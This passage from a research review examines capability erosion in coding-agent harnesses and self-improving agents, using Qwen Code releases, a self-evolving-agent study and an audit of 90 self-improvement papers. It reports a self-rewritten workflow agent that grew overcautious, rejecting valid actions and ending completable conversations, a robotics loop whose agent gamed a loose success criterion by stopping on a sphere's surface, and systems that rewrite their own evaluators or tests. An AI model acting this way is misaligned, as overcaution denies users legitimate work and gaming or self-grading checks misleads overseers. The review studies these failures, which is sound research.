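The result also doesn't show that two years of features, or even one month's, would be wasted on every user. Some of the work, such as translating the interface into other languages, could never have helped with bug repairs. Every run had a ten-minute limit, which may have hurt later releases that take more turns. Those releases may also suit newer models better. With 50 tasks, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

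The increases in token use are easier to trace. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and also solved 26% of tasks, but it used 330,000 tokens and 10.6 tool calls per task, up from 217,000 and 7.3. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this to a rewrite of the file-search tools and a change in how the harness presents tool output to the model. Version 0.3.0 used 600,000 tokens per task, up from 259,000 in its predecessor, but it also solved 33% of the tasks instead of 26%.

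All these changes passed the project's automated checks, as did a change in version 0.5.0 to the code that translates the model's tool requests. The researchers link that change to a drop in solved tasks, but their figures for the size of the drop are inconsistent, so it is weaker evidence than the token counts.

### What tests of a harness's functions leave out

Qwen Code had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on a set of benchmark tasks or limited its token use.

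A test of a search tool can check that a pattern returns the right lines, but not whether a model reading those lines will find the bug after three searches or six. Similarly, a new version of the shell tool could pass the tests with the waiting command, the single word and the three-minute build, but format its output in a way that leads the model to run many commands twice. The ability to fix bugs depends on both the model and the harness, so a test of that ability has to run them together.

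A suite that protects capability therefore needs some tasks that test the whole agent, and the gate should record successes, tokens, tool calls and turns for each one. These counts can reveal a change that the success rate misses, as happened with version 0.1.5. Unsolved tasks in the Qwen Code trial used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones, so the gate should compare the two versions task by task. Otherwise, a harder set of tasks could make the harness look less efficient.

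Token use can drift despite a limit, just as a success rate can. An increase of 1.6% per update compounds to the full 71% over 34 updates, and a rule that allows each candidate 5% more tokens than the incumbent would accept all of them. The agent should therefore also compare the present version's token use with that of an early version, as with success rates.

These tests are slow. Running fifty tasks twice each takes 100 agent runs per candidate, and Qwen Code's project published about ten releases a week, counting early test versions. Ben Sghaier and colleagues think this workload is probably why the project has no such tests.

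### Erosion in agents that change themselves

More direct evidence comes from *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that changed their own workflows, skills, model weights or memory, and looked for capability erosion in each case.

In the workflow trial, an agent began with a short procedure for simple customer-service tasks. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the procedure in response to failures on harder tasks. Many rewrites added a validation step, and each step was a reasonable response to the failure that prompted it. Together, these steps made the agent too cautious. It rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual and ended conversations it could still have completed.

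The skill trial used a fixed-size store that deleted the least-used skills when full. As the agent moved from algebra to geometry to number theory, new skills pushed out old ones that were still useful. In the third trial, small models trained on their own correct answers in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry, and the later training interfered with what they had learned in the earlier subjects. New memory entries also displaced or competed with old ones.

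The researchers compared plain self-modification with a version that tries to protect old abilities. These are examples of the scores on old tasks at the end:

| What the agent changed | Old tasks | Plain | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, with GPT-5.1 | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills, with GPT-5 nano | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Weights of Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy | 29.4% | 30.5% |

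For memory, protection reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3 points to 0.7.

The table compares two finished agents, so the 11 points in the first row are the benefit of protection, not how much the plain agent lost. Yu and colleagues report that scores on old subjects fell from stage to stage in the skill and weight trials, but each had only three stages. The workflow result may also rest on few tasks. Its percentages fit groups of 14, 30 and 24 simple tasks, which would make the advantage about eight tasks out of 68. Erosion appeared in everything these agents could change, but protection had a large effect only on the workflow, the part most like a harness.

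They also offer a mathematical account of the cause. Suppose the agent's state is as good as small adjustments can make it for the old tasks. A small step of size $\eta$ in the direction $g$ that most improves the new tasks then raises the loss, or error, on the old ones by about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the old loss rises in each direction. A large change does no harm if the old tasks don't depend on what it alters, and a smaller one can do a lot of harm if they do. The derivation applies to quantities that vary smoothly, such as weights. There is no half-step between having a validation check and not having one, so for workflows and skills the formula is only an analogy.

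The workflow trial protected old behaviour with a written description instead of a regression suite. The model that rewrote the workflow was told what the original did well, including its main goals, its output rules and the mistakes it avoided, but nothing enforced the description. The protected agent also did better on the hard tasks, at 33.4% against 23.9%, so preserving old behaviour did not reduce new ability in this trial. Enforced protection has been tested over longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, in which SRT's stored tests reduced erosion but did not stop it.

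### How much claims of self-improvement establish

Whether a rising score over many rounds is good evidence of stability depends on how the researchers measured it. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement should help to produce further ones. They recorded which kinds of evidence each study reported, whatever the result.

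| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Final system tested at least partly outside the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 |
| Final system tested on tasks that never influenced any choice | 54 of 90 |
| Such outside tests at several points in the run, among studies claiming gains that accumulate | 27 of 45 |
| At least two complete reruns of the loop with outside tests | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later ways of making improvements compared from the same start with equal resources, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 |

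The table probably makes the field look better than it is. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and people checked a random sample in full. Among the 22 sampled studies of this kind, only 45% tested on tasks that had not influenced any choice, and only 14% audited two or more reruns.

The lack of reruns and outside tests matters because a loop that achieves nothing can still produce a convincing record. Suppose it scores 99 proposals once each on the same tasks and accepts any that beats the best score so far, but no proposal changes the agent's ability. If the random errors are independent, the $i$-th proposal sets a new record with probability $1/(i+1)$, so the expected number of acceptances is

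$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2.$$

With a typical error of 3 points, the final score would be about 7.5 points above the first. With 1,000 proposals, the loop would accept 6.5 useless changes on average. Scores from shared tasks tend to err in the same direction, which makes the effect smaller in practice. But the loop would still, by design, produce a few accepted changes and a curve that never falls.

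To test whether an agent has become better at improving itself, researchers can have its earlier and later improvers work on separate copies of the same system. They need the same starting point because a later version may gain more in a round either because it makes better edits or because its code has become easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in one such test, of MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In a study of AIDE², a discovered agent and a human-designed one improved the same starting system and finished at 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

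A long series of accepted changes can be weak evidence of progress. In one robotics loop that ran for 123 rounds, the robot never completed the target task, even though the loop accepted a change only after it had passed replays of old cases, paired trials in new scenes and a separate held-out task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful if it came within a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop on the sphere's surface. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the evaluator used the wrong criterion for reaching. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill change that the loop accepted.

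Gains can also fade on tasks other than those that guide the loop. In a system for reading electrocardiograms, the error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gains in successive rounds were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. It is hard to say how common this is, because 64 of the 90 studies do not pair development scores with outside tests in a way that would show it.

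### How long the runs are

The available runs differ in what changed, who changed it and what kept the changes in check.

| Evidence | What changed | Length | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Other software | 3 tasks | Hidden from the agents |
| *SWE-CI* | Other software | Up to 20 rounds | Fixed, with no gate |
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues | A harness, edited by its contributors | 35 releases | Function tests, with a benchmark applied afterwards |
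| Yu and colleagues | The agent's own skills or weights | 3 subjects | Benchmarks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness | 80 rounds | A fixed benchmark |
| Kitchen Loop | Mostly two commercial products | Over 285 rounds | A growing suite |
| SRT | The agent's own skills | Up to 1,000 rounds | Eight stored checks per skill |

Run lengths are not directly comparable, because a round can be a one-line edit to a skill or a release with thousands of changed lines. The strictest gates have also been tested only in short runs. TRUST kept the largest loss during a run close to zero on average, but its runs lasted only 30 rounds.

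Very few studies combine an agent that rewrites itself with a suite that the agent extends. In 52 of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, the system changed part of itself. Only 14 studies had a system that changed its own evaluator, grading rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern such changes. The 14 include systems that revise a model judge or a rubric, so fewer than 14 must add regression tests for their own code.

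Among the longer runs, SRT comes closest, because the agent's own skills change and the store of checks grows with them. But the rest of the harness stays fixed.
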